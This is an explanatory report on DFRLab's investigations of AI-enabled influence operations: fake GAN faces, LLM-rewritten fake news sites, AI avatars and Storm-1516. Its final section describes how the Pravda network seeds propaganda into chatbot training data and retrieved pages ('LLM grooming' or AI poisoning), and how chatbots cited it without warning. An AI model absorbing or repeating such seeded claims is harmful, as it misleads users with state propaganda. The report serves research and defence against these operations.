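# The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and AI-enabled influence operations

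## What the lab is, how it investigates and what it says on AI policy

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, DC. Its staff investigate influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them or how they work. They use open-source investigation, which relies on evidence anyone can look up, such as social media posts, domain records, web archives and satellite images. The lab began in 2016 with a narrow aim, which it describes as analysing disinformation about Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and proving from open sources that Russians were there.

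The lab's scope is now much wider. The Atlantic Council says the lab has conducted over 1,000 investigations worldwide, presumably including short case studies as well as long reports. The lab is one of the council's five technology programs, alongside the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Capacity Building Initiative and the Democracy + Tech Initiative. The Democracy + Tech Initiative developed as the lab's policy practice, and its fellows still have the lab's name in their job titles.

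DFRLab divides its work into three areas: original research, training and standards for other investigators, and policy recommendations. Another Atlantic Council center, the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, rather than DFRLab, does foresight work.

As of early December 2026, Graham Brookie runs the lab as senior director and oversees all five technology programs as a vice president of the council. He joined in 2017 after working at the White House and National Security Council under Barack Obama. Emerson T. Brooking, the director of strategy, oversees the work on foreign information manipulation. He took leave in 2022 and 2023 to advise the US Defense Department on cyber policy. Published staff counts vary. Brookie's DFRLab biography lists over three dozen people in seventeen countries, while the lab's general description in July 2026 listed more than 30 experts and staff on five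 continents. An older, undated biography at Tech Policy Press lists more than 50 experts on six continents, so either the lab has shrunk or it has changed whom it counts.

### How an investigation runs

Two more terms are common in this work. Coordinated inauthentic behavior is Facebook's name for groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. An operation can involve either one without the other, and neither term implies that the content is false.

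An investigation usually starts from a lead, such as a previously unknown news site, a story that its supposed publisher never ran, or a tip from a local partner. Before Moldova's 2025 elections, the lead was a spate of new media outlets aimed at Moldovan voters. The lab examined one of them, REST Media, with GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava.

In the collection stage, researchers search for the same text, image or link elsewhere and list every account and site that carried it, with times. For a website, they also collect technical records, such as the domain's registration date, the server that hosts it, and other sites that share its security certificate or advertising codes. These records often lead from one domain to a dozen more. The recorded times also let researchers measure spread. In September 2026, the lab traced a fake Politico story that blamed Europe for a Russian ban on Armenian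 tomatoes and found that the claim had reached eighteen languages in 29 hours, according to the summary in DFRLab's *Latest publications*.

Researchers then test whether the accounts are acting together. They look for identical wording posted within seconds, accounts opened on the same day, profile pictures from a single source, or posting times that match office hours in another country. Each sign is weak evidence alone, because enthusiasts copy and paste, and thousands of unrelated websites can share one cheap server. The case is stronger when the same accounts show several signs that have no innocent reason to occur together, and when ordinary accounts discussing the same subject don't show them.

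Researchers have to archive material throughout an investigation because platforms delete networks and operators delete their own posts, often on the day a report comes out. After that, outsiders can check only the saved copies.

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. In its review of the year, DFRLab (2025) reported that website forensics linked the outlet REST Media to Rybar, a Russian actor already under sanctions, and took this as an example of sanctioned operators replacing their assets to get around the restrictions. Such forensics can show that the same people run two sites, but they are much weaker evidence about who gave those people their instructions.

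The lab then publishes the case study, often jointly. An October 2026 piece on networks that spread fear of war before Armenia's elections has authors from the lab, the Armenian fact-checking site FIP.am, and two outside groups, LetsData and Erebus. Local partners contribute knowledge of the language and political context. Their agreement with the findings isn't quite independent confirmation, because they worked on the same data.

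### False, coordinated, state-run

These case studies involve three separate findings: that content is false, that accounts are coordinated, and that a particular state is responsible. Each needs its own evidence and can be true without the others, but people who read the studies quickly tend to merge them.

To find out whether a claim is false, investigators check it against the facts. They can call Politico to confirm whether it ran the tomato story, but they learn nothing from the call about the people who shared the story, many of whom may have believed it. They identify coordination by how accounts behave, since a network of fake accounts can post accurate news and still mislead people about who runs it. To attribute an operation to a state, they need evidence tying the operators to that state, such as payments, staff, infrastructure or leaked documents. The best such evidence very often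 belongs to a platform or an intelligence agency and isn't public.

A case from June 2026 shows why the question of state involvement has to stay separate. The lab found two coordinated networks active on the same Philippine activists' Facebook pages. A domestic network attacked the pages to discredit them, while a Chinese network exploited them to attack the Philippine government. Someone who noticed only the coordinated accounts and assumed a single culprit would have misattributed one network's activity.

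The three findings also don't show whether anybody was persuaded. The lab does sometimes report that operations achieved little. It described a China-linked network aimed at the Tibetan parliament-in-exile as growing more sophisticated but limited in reach, and it found Armenian media resilient against Russian-origin content before the 2026 vote.

### The Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker

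During a US presidential campaign, accusations of foreign interference become political events themselves. The lab counted at least ten major accusations in September 2020 alone, from intelligence agencies, technology companies, campaigns and political appointees, and some contradicted each other. It responded by creating a public database, the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker (FIAT). DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) introduced the first edition with 65 cases involving 17 foreign nations. DFRLab (2024) launched the second edition on 23 October 2024 with more than 40 cases, and the total had passed 75 by January 2025, according to DFRLab's *a look back at 2024* (2025).

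Each entry is an accusation, and the lab grades the accusation rather than the operation behind it. The lab includes an accusation only if it concerns foreign interference by mainly digital means, is new, and bears on the election. The lab uses an Australian government definition of interference, which covers conduct by a foreign actor that is "coercive, corrupting, deceptive, or clandestine". That definition excludes the daily output of openly state-run media such as RT. The lab makes an exception to the novelty rule for prominent accusers. It includes a president's claim regardless of the evidence, but includes a mid-level official's op-ed only if it discloses new information.

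The lab then checks the accusation against eighteen true-or-false statements and awards a point for each true one. False or irrelevant statements earn no points.

| Group | Points | What earns them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | 5 | No financial interest in the result; diversified and transparent funding; no strong ideological endorsement; no tie to a campaign; no record of promoting misinformation |
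| Objectivity (or bias) | 3 | Neutral wording; an accurate headline; facts kept apart from argument |
| Evidence | 5 | Methods and platforms shown; engagement and impact put in context; responsible actors and states named; their goal explained; use of information only this source could have |
| Transparency | 5 | Open data or archived links; a clear method; replicable from open sources; limits acknowledged; outside corroboration |

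In the 2020 edition, the lab called a score of 15 or more "especially reliable" and advised careful scrutiny of anything scoring 6 or below. Both editions use the same 18 statements, so a case from 2020 can show how they work.

On 21 February 2020 news broke that US intelligence officials had told Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign about Russian attempts at interference. The lab called the news vague and listed it among the least transparent cases in the dataset. A generous grader might give the source all five points for credibility and the coverage all three for objectivity. Under evidence, the claim would earn one point for naming Russia and another for resting on intelligence that only the government holds, but it is too vague to earn any for methods, engagement or goals. Under transparency, it has no dataset, no method and nothing to replicate, so it would earn nothing if it also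 lacked stated limits and outside confirmation. The total would then be ten out of eighteen. The lab's graders, who had the full coverage, may have reached a different total, but it would still be middling, with most of the points coming from a respectable source and few from anything a reader could check.

So the total is less useful than the four parts. A source with a clean record that writes soberly but offers no evidence or method would score eight, which is outside the range the lab tells readers to scrutinise. Two of the statements are also hard to satisfy together, since information that only one party can obtain is difficult for anyone else to replicate. And a low score doesn't make an accusation false, because the Russian effort could have been real even if the public account of it was poor.

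Impact gets a separate measure, and this changed between editions in a way that makes the two hard to compare. In 2020 the lab added up Facebook, Twitter and Reddit engagement with articles about an accusation over the following seven days. By that measure the Sanders story was one of the two or so biggest in the dataset, as was a claim by unnamed officials that "foreign adversaries" had infiltrated the George Floyd protests. Then Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied much of the data, and platforms restricted other access. For 2024 the lab switched to the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a former fellow of the lab, designed in 2020. It has six categories:

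- Category One: the material stays on one platform, in the community where it first appeared.
- Category Two: it spreads beyond that community on one platform, or appears on several without spreading.
- Category Three: it spreads on several platforms but not into mainstream media.
- Category Four: mainstream media report it.
- Category Five: a celebrity amplifies or endorses it.
- Category Six: it brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

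The Breakout Scale tracks the spread of an operation's own messages, rather than the spread of the accusation as the old measure did. It is probably a better indicator of how dangerous an operation is, but it can't be used for an accusation like the Sanders one, which identified no messages to follow. The lab partly made up for this with daily counts of posts on X that paired a country's name with words like "interference" or "propaganda", though these counts measure talk about interference in general, not how much attention any single claim drew.

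By this grading, technology companies backed their accusations with more public evidence than US agencies did in both 2020 and 2024. Government announcements and actions made up almost half of the first 40-odd cases in 2024. The 2020 data also suggest that politics may have influenced the choice of target. US government officials made 14 of the 37 claims against Russia since the 2018 midterms and 10 of the 19 against China. Every claim against China came after the pandemic had reached the United States. This pattern is consistent with an administration that had a motive to blame China, but also with a real change in Chinese behaviour, and the counts can't separate the two.

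### Information Manipulation Sets

FIAT handles accusations one at a time, but by 2026 so many groups in Europe were documenting Russian incidents that it was hard to tell which reports described the same operation. *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) addresses this problem. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, a European Union term. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, ran the working group behind the report. The DFRLab endorsed it, as did the research groups CheckFirst and Cassini, the EU's diplomatic service, the German foreign ministry and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Endorsing the report did not commit them to every position in it.

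The report's central unit of analysis is the Information Manipulation Set, a group of behaviours, tools and tactics that probably belong to the same threat actor. Analysts record incidents at the tactical level, group them into sets by narrative and infrastructure at the operational level, and connect each set to an actor and its intentions at the strategic level. The working group identified five main sets aimed at European audiences: Doppelganger, Media Brands/RRN, Undercut, Storm-1516 and Overload. A single Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, runs the first three with different tactics and channels. Without the sets, an analyst might treat these three as unrelated campaigns or, because they share an operator, as a single campaign.

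CheckFirst describes the framework as a joint creation of the endorsing organisations, while EU DisinfoLab credits VIGINUM with the model and the working group with applying it. The framework changes what an investigator has to prove. A lab researcher who finds a new fake news story in the Baltics can argue that it matches Storm-1516 and then rely on the existing public attribution of Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence, as the lab did in September 2026. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake about the set, or a loose match to it, carries over into every later case.

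The group also used the sets to check enforcement of EU sanctions and found it patchy. The Social Design Agency could still get services from companies in the EU despite an asset freeze. One of the group's recommendations is to label the sets in platforms' takedown databases so that researchers can follow the same operation across sites.

### AI policy

Most of the lab's writing on AI policy consists of signed arguments by individual fellows. Readers can check a case study's findings against archived posts, but they have to judge these arguments by their reasoning.

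*Scaling Trust on the Web*, a 2023 report from a task force the lab convened, dealt mainly with trust and safety, the work companies do to limit abuse on their services. It described generative AI as one of several technologies likely to worsen existing harms. By 2026 the lab was treating AI as a subject in itself.

In the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (July 2026), Konstantinos Komaitis argues that governments have produced plenty of AI principles but too few institutions to carry them out. Komaitis wants the new AI safety institutes to work as a federated network, with common standards for reporting incidents, shared evaluation methods and regular measurement of who can do what. Regional bodies would play a large part, because tests from a handful of rich countries can miss how a system performs in other languages and societies. Komaitis also argues that technical cooperation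 needn't wait for a political agreement, which seems right for incident reporting. But the paper opens with the question of who is responsible for making trust in AI work, and a network without a named funder or any power to compel disclosure is only a partial answer.

Eto Buziashvili's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (Atlantic Council, September 2026) is closest to the lab's investigative work. It examines a Russian law that covers models with at least a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Developers who want official "sovereign" or "national" status must run their models in Russian-owned data centers in Russia and pass a check against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law doesn't list banned prompts, so developers have reason to censor more than it requires. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, is already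 pitching cheap, adaptable models to countries that can't afford to build their own. Buziashvili objects that buyers may only swap one dependence for another, since Russia could keep control of hosting, updates and filters, and is itself looking to China for chips. The argument is a forecast based on the law and Sberbank's pitch. The detailed rules for the two categories aren't due until March 2027, and the terms of any export contract could weaken or confirm the argument.

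*Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework* (Scott 2026) advises companies, chiefly drug makers, on EU rules and does not deal with propaganda. Mark Scott, of the Democracy + Tech Initiative, wrote it for the Cyber Statecraft Initiative. EU privacy law, the AI Act and new rules on health data together push firms to bring their models to European data inside secure facilities instead of shipping the data abroad. Scott recommends that they design for this from the start, invest in local data systems and treat compliance as an advantage over smaller rivals. Scott writes that large pooled global datasets no longer comply with EU rules, but is less strict elsewhere and says that health data can still be transferred to the United States under certain conditions.

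In September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. That month Kenton Thibaut, who writes on China for the lab, advised readers in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Thibaut, 2026) not to expect the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule it out. The summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies and a promise to meet again within two months. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intends to slow down. The incident line is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI accidents, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

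## Fake faces, generated articles and fabricated video in covert campaigns

On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed more than 900 accounts, pages and groups that promoted The BL (short for The Beauty of Life), a pro-Trump news outlet. Some of the accounts had profile photos of people who didn't exist. DFRLab and Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had studied part of the network before the removal. Their joint report, *#OperationFFS* by Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019), named the case Operation Fake Face Swarm. DFRLab (2019) described the case as the first large-scale use of fake faces that the researchers knew of.

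Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of security policy, listed the network's 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. The network focused mainly on the United States, but the vast majority of those followers were elsewhere. Facebook put the network's ad spending at just under $9.5 million, including ads from genuine accounts.

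### How the faces worked, and how they failed

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture, either a real photo or one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Write D(x) for that probability and G(z) for the picture that the generator makes from random numbers z. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following sum and the generator to lower it:

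average of log D(x) over real photos + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

Early in training, the generator produces smears, and the discriminator might give them a 0.01 probability of being real. If training goes well, that probability ends up near 0.5 for every picture, because the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated pictures from real ones. An operator then needs only the generator, since each new list of random numbers produces a new face.

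Generated faces appeal to people running fake accounts mainly because there is no original photo for investigators to find with a reverse image search, a routine check on suspicious profile pictures. Over three months of coverage, the fact-checking site Snopes (2020) saw The BL's accounts adapt by moving from stolen pictures to obvious stock photos and then to generated faces.

GANs of that period learned which patterns of pixels tend to occur together but had no model of objects. Their errors appeared in glasses, earrings and backgrounds, which vary much more between training photos than eyes and noses do. WIRED's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) reproduced the photo of "Alfonzo Macias", an administrator of one of the groups, which had asymmetrical glasses and a blurred background. Experts at the University of Naples Federico II told the researchers they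 were 99.9% certain that a GAN had made this particular photo.

Published counts of the fake faces differ. The lab's summary mentions "dozens" of accounts with AI-generated pictures, while WIRED reported that the researchers had found 18 images that a GAN had probably made. One figure counts accounts and the other counts images, so both could be right if several accounts used the same face. The 18 may also have been only the images the researchers were most sure of. Neither source explains the gap. A few dozen is a small part of 610 accounts, though the researchers saw only a subset of the network and the full number may have been higher.

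The researchers could have exposed the accounts even if the fake faces had been perfect. Some accounts were opened in batches a few minutes apart. Some posted through Postcron, a scheduling tool that kept up their posting rate automatically. Many shared almost only The BL's posts, plus a little Epoch Times material. In some groups every administrator was fake, and many groups about US politics had managers in Vietnam. A few operators gave a persona a stolen photo of the wrong sex.

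### Who was behind The BL

Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, the US company behind The Epoch Times, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. The Epoch Times and The BL both denied being connected, as The BL had already told Snopes (2019) before the removal. After the removal, Stephen Gregory, the publisher of The Epoch Times, said that a former employee had founded The BL and that it employed other former staff. He said this was not evidence of a link between the organisations (The Hill, *Facebook, Twitter remove accounts tied to inauthentic pro-Trump network*).

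Shared former staff are weak evidence of a link between The BL and Epoch Media Group, even though Snopes found that they included The BL's editor-in-chief and the chief executive of its parent company. Facebook had stronger evidence. A spokesperson told The Post Millennial that executives of The BL had been active administrators of Epoch Media Group pages until that morning. The innocent explanation is that nobody had removed their old permissions, and the same article describes a long delay in doing so, but "active" suggests that the executives were still using them.

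In August 2020 Facebook removed another 303 accounts and 181 pages and identified Truthmedia as a supplier of fake personas. Truthmedia's clients included The BL and The Epoch Times, according to Snopes (2020). A shared contractor is stronger evidence of a link between the two than a shared past employer. The Epoch Times maintained its position and "vehemently denies" involvement, according to an October 2020 editor's note on NPR Illinois' *Snopes, Facebook And Fake Accounts* (2019).

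### From rarity to routine

Generated faces soon became common in covert campaigns. A year after the BL case, the lab found them in a network of 663 Facebook and 388 Instagram accounts supporting Kirchnerism, an Argentine political movement. The lab could not identify the operator, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021). By 2022, more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Meta, Facebook's parent company, took down used GAN-generated profile pictures, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022).

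The visual clues were becoming less useful. OPB also reported a study in which people had just a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a face was real or generated. Many later tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) looked at how generative models make profile pictures and warned that the trend might be making AI images harder to identify, although experts and users could still often spot revealing patterns.

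AI-generated video came next. In late 2022 Graphika saw a few clips of AI-generated presenters in Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese operation that hides political posts among generic spam. *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (Graphika, 2023) describes the clips.

### France, 2024: the prompts left in the text

Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of writing to predict and produce text, gave operators a cheap way to fill a fake news site. France held a snap parliamentary election on 30 June and 7 July 2024. Shortly before the first round, a website impersonating Emmanuel Macron's party offered €100 to anyone who voted for its candidates. A site called France en colère ("France in anger") promoted the offer.

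The lab downloaded all 5,486 articles on that site. At least 237 still contained instructions to a language model, most often a request in French to rewrite the article "taking a conservative stance against the Macron administration's liberal policies". Some articles posted after the first round of voting opened with a model's reply offering a short title. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) compared these articles with stories in *La Croix*, *Le Figaro* and other papers and found that the operators had copied real journalism, some of it from behind paywalls.

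Leftover prompts are some of the most direct evidence of AI use, but they reveal only the articles where the rewriting failed. Among 52 articles that cited major French newspapers, 14 contained the prompt and the other 38 appeared to be successful rewrites. If the lab's reading of those 38 is correct, leftover prompts exposed only about a quarter of the AI-written articles in that group.

The link to the election is looser than the lab's title suggests. Most of the articles with prompts dated from February and March, and Macron didn't call the election until June, so they were made for other purposes. Some of the evidence of Russian involvement is also weak. The lab found a Cyrillic letter in the fake party site's code, which is suggestive. It also noted that a banner image carried the time zone GMT+2, which matches the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The lab called this evidence speculative,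 and it is weaker still because Paris is also on GMT+2 in June. The articles provided better evidence, since most were reposts from a defunct site that the security company Recorded Future had already tied to Russian operations. The lab concluded only that the campaign could be the latest version of CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that Recorded Future had described that May.

The lab gave no audience figures for the site. Two days before the first round, Recorded Future's *Sombres Influences* (2024) judged that the Russian and Iranian networks targeting the election were so far having a negligible impact. CopyCop kept operating and later probably switched to running its own uncensored copies of Meta's Llama 3 model, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. An operator that runs its own copy of a model has no AI company monitoring its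 requests or able to close its account.

### Romania and Moldova, 2025: hired faces

DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes a network that again used AI-generated people, this time moving and talking. The lab counted 215 accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram (its figures for the three platforms add up to 212). The accounts backed far-right candidates in Romania's rerun presidential election and accused Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of interfering in it. Much of the output was about Moldova, including 2,298 videos that alluded to Sandu's party.

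The lab identified AI-generated videos by traces of the products used to make them. Videos from a fake news brand, ono.news, had the watermark of D-ID, a company that sells talking avatars. Another presenter matched a stock character from DreamFace, an app that generates artificial humans. The operators also used real footage, presenting stock film from December 2020 as protests after a candidate's arrest in 2025. Some accounts had posted family pictures before autumn 2024 and then switched to politics, which suggests that someone had hijacked or repurposed them.

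From December 2024 to early June 2025, the network published 8,514 posts, which received at least 16 million views and 681,000 likes. That averages about 1,900 views a post, although one video had nearly 300,000. The lab couldn't say who ran the network and called its efficacy "difficult to estimate". It also didn't separate posts with avatars from posts without them, so the totals can't show whether the avatars helped.

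The technique appeared again in Moldova the following spring. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes accounts that posted generated scenes of crowds along with calls to demonstrate on 25 March. The scenes were meant to make the protest look as if it already had support.

### Venezuela, January 2026: a state broadcaster's meme

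After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV mocked American interventions in an AI-generated, English-language parody of a popular meme song. CCTV published the parody openly on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, while inauthentic accounts promoted it covertly on X. Similar accounts spread other AI-generated media claiming that Washington wanted Venezuela's oil. These accounts behaved like Spamouflage, but the lab described them only as likely linked to Chinese sources.

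The video got over 2.1 million likes on Douyin but, according to DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026), barely any organic engagement on X. The quality of the AI can't explain the difference, since the video was the same. CCTV has a huge audience on Douyin, while the fake accounts on X had almost none. English-speaking users may also not have found the video funny.

DFRLab's *How Russia’s influence machine mobilized immediately after Maduro’s capture* (2026) found two Russian accounts affiliated with Storm-1516 sharing the same AI-generated video. One presented it as proof of protests against Maduro, while the other debunked it. The accounts may have been dividing the work, or each may have been sharing whatever was circulating to get attention.

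### Storm-1516 in Armenia and the Baltic states

One of those two accounts, @its_The_Dr, also appears in the lab's largest study of Storm-1516, which covers 45 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026. The campaigns spread invented stories about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, such as a plan to hand over territory or a ban on statues of Jesus. The study, *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), collected over 1,650 posts on X and looked for accounts that repeatedly posted nearly the same text.

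To measure this, the lab gave each word or pair of words in a post a weight, which rises with how often the term occurs in the post and falls with how many other posts contain it. If all 40 posts in a campaign mention Pashinyan, the rarity factor for his name is the logarithm of 40/40, which is zero, so the name gets no weight. A phrase that occurs in only two of the posts has a rarity factor of the logarithm of 40/2, about 3. The lab then compared the weights in each pair of posts, scored their similarity from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (identical), and treated any score above 0.75 as a sign of a common template. Six accounts, including @its_The_Dr, posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns each.

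The lab cautioned that reporters covering the same event also share vocabulary, and that translating some posts into English before the comparison may have raised those posts' scores. It also disclosed that it used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help write the script.

There is much less evidence that the operators used AI. Three of the fake news sites carried articles in fluent Armenian with stray Russian words, including Russian stems with correct Armenian endings. The lab found nothing similar in the mainstream Armenian outlets it checked, and inferred that the operators used an automated pipeline to translate from Russian. In the body of the study, the lab describes this as suspected rather than confirmed, but in the conclusion it treats the operators' reliance on automated translation as settled. The more cautious wording is right, because a hurried human editor working from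 a machine draft could leave the same traces. The lab documented no AI-made video in these campaigns.

The lab's best technical evidence in this case came from image files and did not involve AI. Eighteen Armenian-language sites gave their image files random names drawn from the same unusual subset of letters and digits, while 43 other Armenian outlets that the lab checked as a control did not. On 13 May, fifteen of the eighteen received an identical image within 45 minutes. This strongly suggests a single publishing tool, though the lab noted that it doesn't by itself identify Storm-1516 as the owner. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) counted 56 Storm-1516 domains aimed at Armenia and found that seventeen domains had earlier hosted fake sites targeting French municipal elections.

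Storm-1516 shows signs of moving away from AI-written sites. According to VIGINUM and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, both cited by the lab, it has shifted towards placing stories in real foreign outlets and then quoting them on X as "Turkish media reports". More than half of the stories in the Armenian study first appeared in established Turkish media. The lab found no technical links between those outlets and did not establish that they knowingly took part.

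In August 2026 the same operation turned to the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) traced four falsehoods, spread between 30 July and 17 August, to X accounts used in earlier Storm-1516 campaigns. The identifying pattern was the use of cloned websites and logos of reputable media, which can be forged without AI. An example of this kind of falsehood is a story on X that a Ukrainian soldier had shot three NATO troops during an exercise in Latvia, which the Lithuanian news site 15min covered in *Latvijoje*. The lab called the targeting worrying at a time when NATO governments feared Russia would test the alliance. Lithuania's armed forces nevertheless assessed hostile information pressure on their country that month as low, according to Daily Baltic's *Russian narratives focused on Kaliningrad and elections, military says* (2026).

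The lab's description of the sponsor became simpler between the two reports. In July it noted that Microsoft considered the operation a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the old St Petersburg troll farm, while press reports named a suspected officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as the operation's paymaster. VIGINUM had corroborated the officer's links but couldn't confirm his direct involvement. In September the lab relied on the public attribution to the GRU.

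### Did AI make the campaigns more effective?

AI clearly saved the operators effort. If rewriting an article by hand took half an hour, the 237 French articles with leftover prompts would alone have taken about 118 hours. But the effort saved doesn't show whether a campaign changed what people believe or do, because one that takes a tenth of the effort can still reach nobody.

The lab's figures for reach can't show whether AI helped. They are mostly totals and averages, which a few viral posts can raise even if most of the output gets little attention. The figures also come from different kinds of platforms. The Romanian network got about 43 likes per thousand views, mostly on services built around short video and pictures. In a sample of fifteen Armenian campaigns on X, 475 posts drew 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, just over one per thousand views. X counts a view when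 a post appears on someone's screen, so many of those people may have scrolled past without reading it.

The Armenian operation still drew the most views of any covert campaign described so far, and it had the least evidence of AI. Other factors may explain the views. The lab assessed with moderate confidence that some accounts were taking money to post, and seven of them belonged to a commercial network that had earlier promoted Storm-1516 stories in Hungary. Paid verification, which X's ranking favours, doesn't seem to explain the numbers, since campaigns with similar shares of verified accounts got very different results. Judging by language, the views did not come mainly from voters, since 91% of the sampled posts were in English. That fits an attempt to damage Armenia's reputation abroad, so the lab's finding that Armenian media were resilient is only partial evidence that the operation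 failed. The campaigns did have at least one visible effect in Armenia. ISD reported that the prime minister's press secretary felt obliged to respond publicly.

Graphika reached a similar judgement from a wider set of cases. Its report *Cheap Tricks* describes expectations that AI would make influence operations more sophisticated as "largely overstated". The company repeatedly found poor grammar, watermarked profile pictures and stiff presenters in operations with limited reach among real users. This evidence is biased towards failed operations, because those with visible flaws such as watermarks are the easiest to catch, and a well-made synthetic campaign might not be in anyone's dataset.

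A better test would compare posts with and without AI from the same network, on the same platform and subject, and measure whether the people who saw them changed their minds. None of these studies did that. The closest thing to a success for AI content was outside the election cases. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found more than two dozen channels with synthetic hosts that imitated news about the war in Ukraine and occasionally inserted invented events, such as the total destruction of the port in Mykolaiv. The low cost of AI probably did matter there, because the channels offered a constant supply of video on a subject that millions of people were already following. The view count doesn't show how many viewers believed the port had been destroyed.

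## Russian propaganda in chatbots, and Grok as a wartime fact-checker

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It has no connection with the older Russian site Pravda.ru. The network has hardly any readers, whereas the campaigns described so far depended on people seeing them. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By 2026 the network had nearly 300 sites, according to the news site Decode39.

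One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes about 10,000 articles a day. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably meant for machines and named the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material online so that language models absorb or cite it. DFRLab also calls this "AI poisoning".

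The evidence that the network aims to influence AI is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but TigerWeb runs its sites. A contractor paid per article would also produce a huge volume of articles that nobody reads, even without intending to influence AI.

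### Retrieval and training

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is through training, in which a developer collects billions of web pages, filters them, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next word well. After training, the model no longer uses the pages themselves, only what it learned from them, which is spread across its parameters. A story published after the training data was collected can't reach an answer this way.

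In retrieval, a chatbot fetches web pages while it answers. The software runs a search, picks a few results and passes their text to the model along with the question. A new page can affect answers within hours, and it stops affecting them when the search no longer returns it.

Blocking a Pravda domain stops a company's chatbot from fetching pages there, but it doesn't remove articles the model has already trained on. The lab argues that only a full and very expensive retraining can do that. Further training might still change how the chatbot answers without erasing what it absorbed. Blocking doesn't fully solve the retrieval problem either because, as NewsGuard pointed out, the network keeps adding domains, and its articles are copies, so a chatbot can find the same claims at the original source.

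Retrieved pages can change a chatbot's answer. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from various countries' state media and asked them about disputed territories. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English. But the researchers chose the articles, so the experiment does not measure how often an ordinary question would bring up such pages.

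### Wikipedia, Community Notes and four chatbots

In March 2025 the lab and CheckFirst published *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. They found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About 79% of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in the English edition. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, which the lab considers the network's first site.

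The lab wrote that the sources had been "strategically utilized" to record the war as it happened. A count of links can't show that the use was strategic, because an editor who wanted a local report from Crimea could have cited crimea-news.com without knowing who ran it. Wikipedia's text also includes only the editor's sentence, not the linked Pravda article, so a model trained on Wikipedia is trained on the article only if a crawler has collected it separately.

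The study also found that 153 Community Notes, the user-written corrections shown beneath posts on X, cited the network. Most cited Pravda sites to debunk them. Around 25 dealt with fake "E! News" videos claiming that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars. So the notes are mainly evidence that users were catching some, but not all, of the network's claims. CheckFirst's partial sample for early 2025 alone had 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com.

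The researchers ran "a simple test" on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. None warned users about the network or refused to direct them to it, even when their sources included reports exposing it. The lab published screenshots but no failure rate, so the test shows that this could happen but not how often.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

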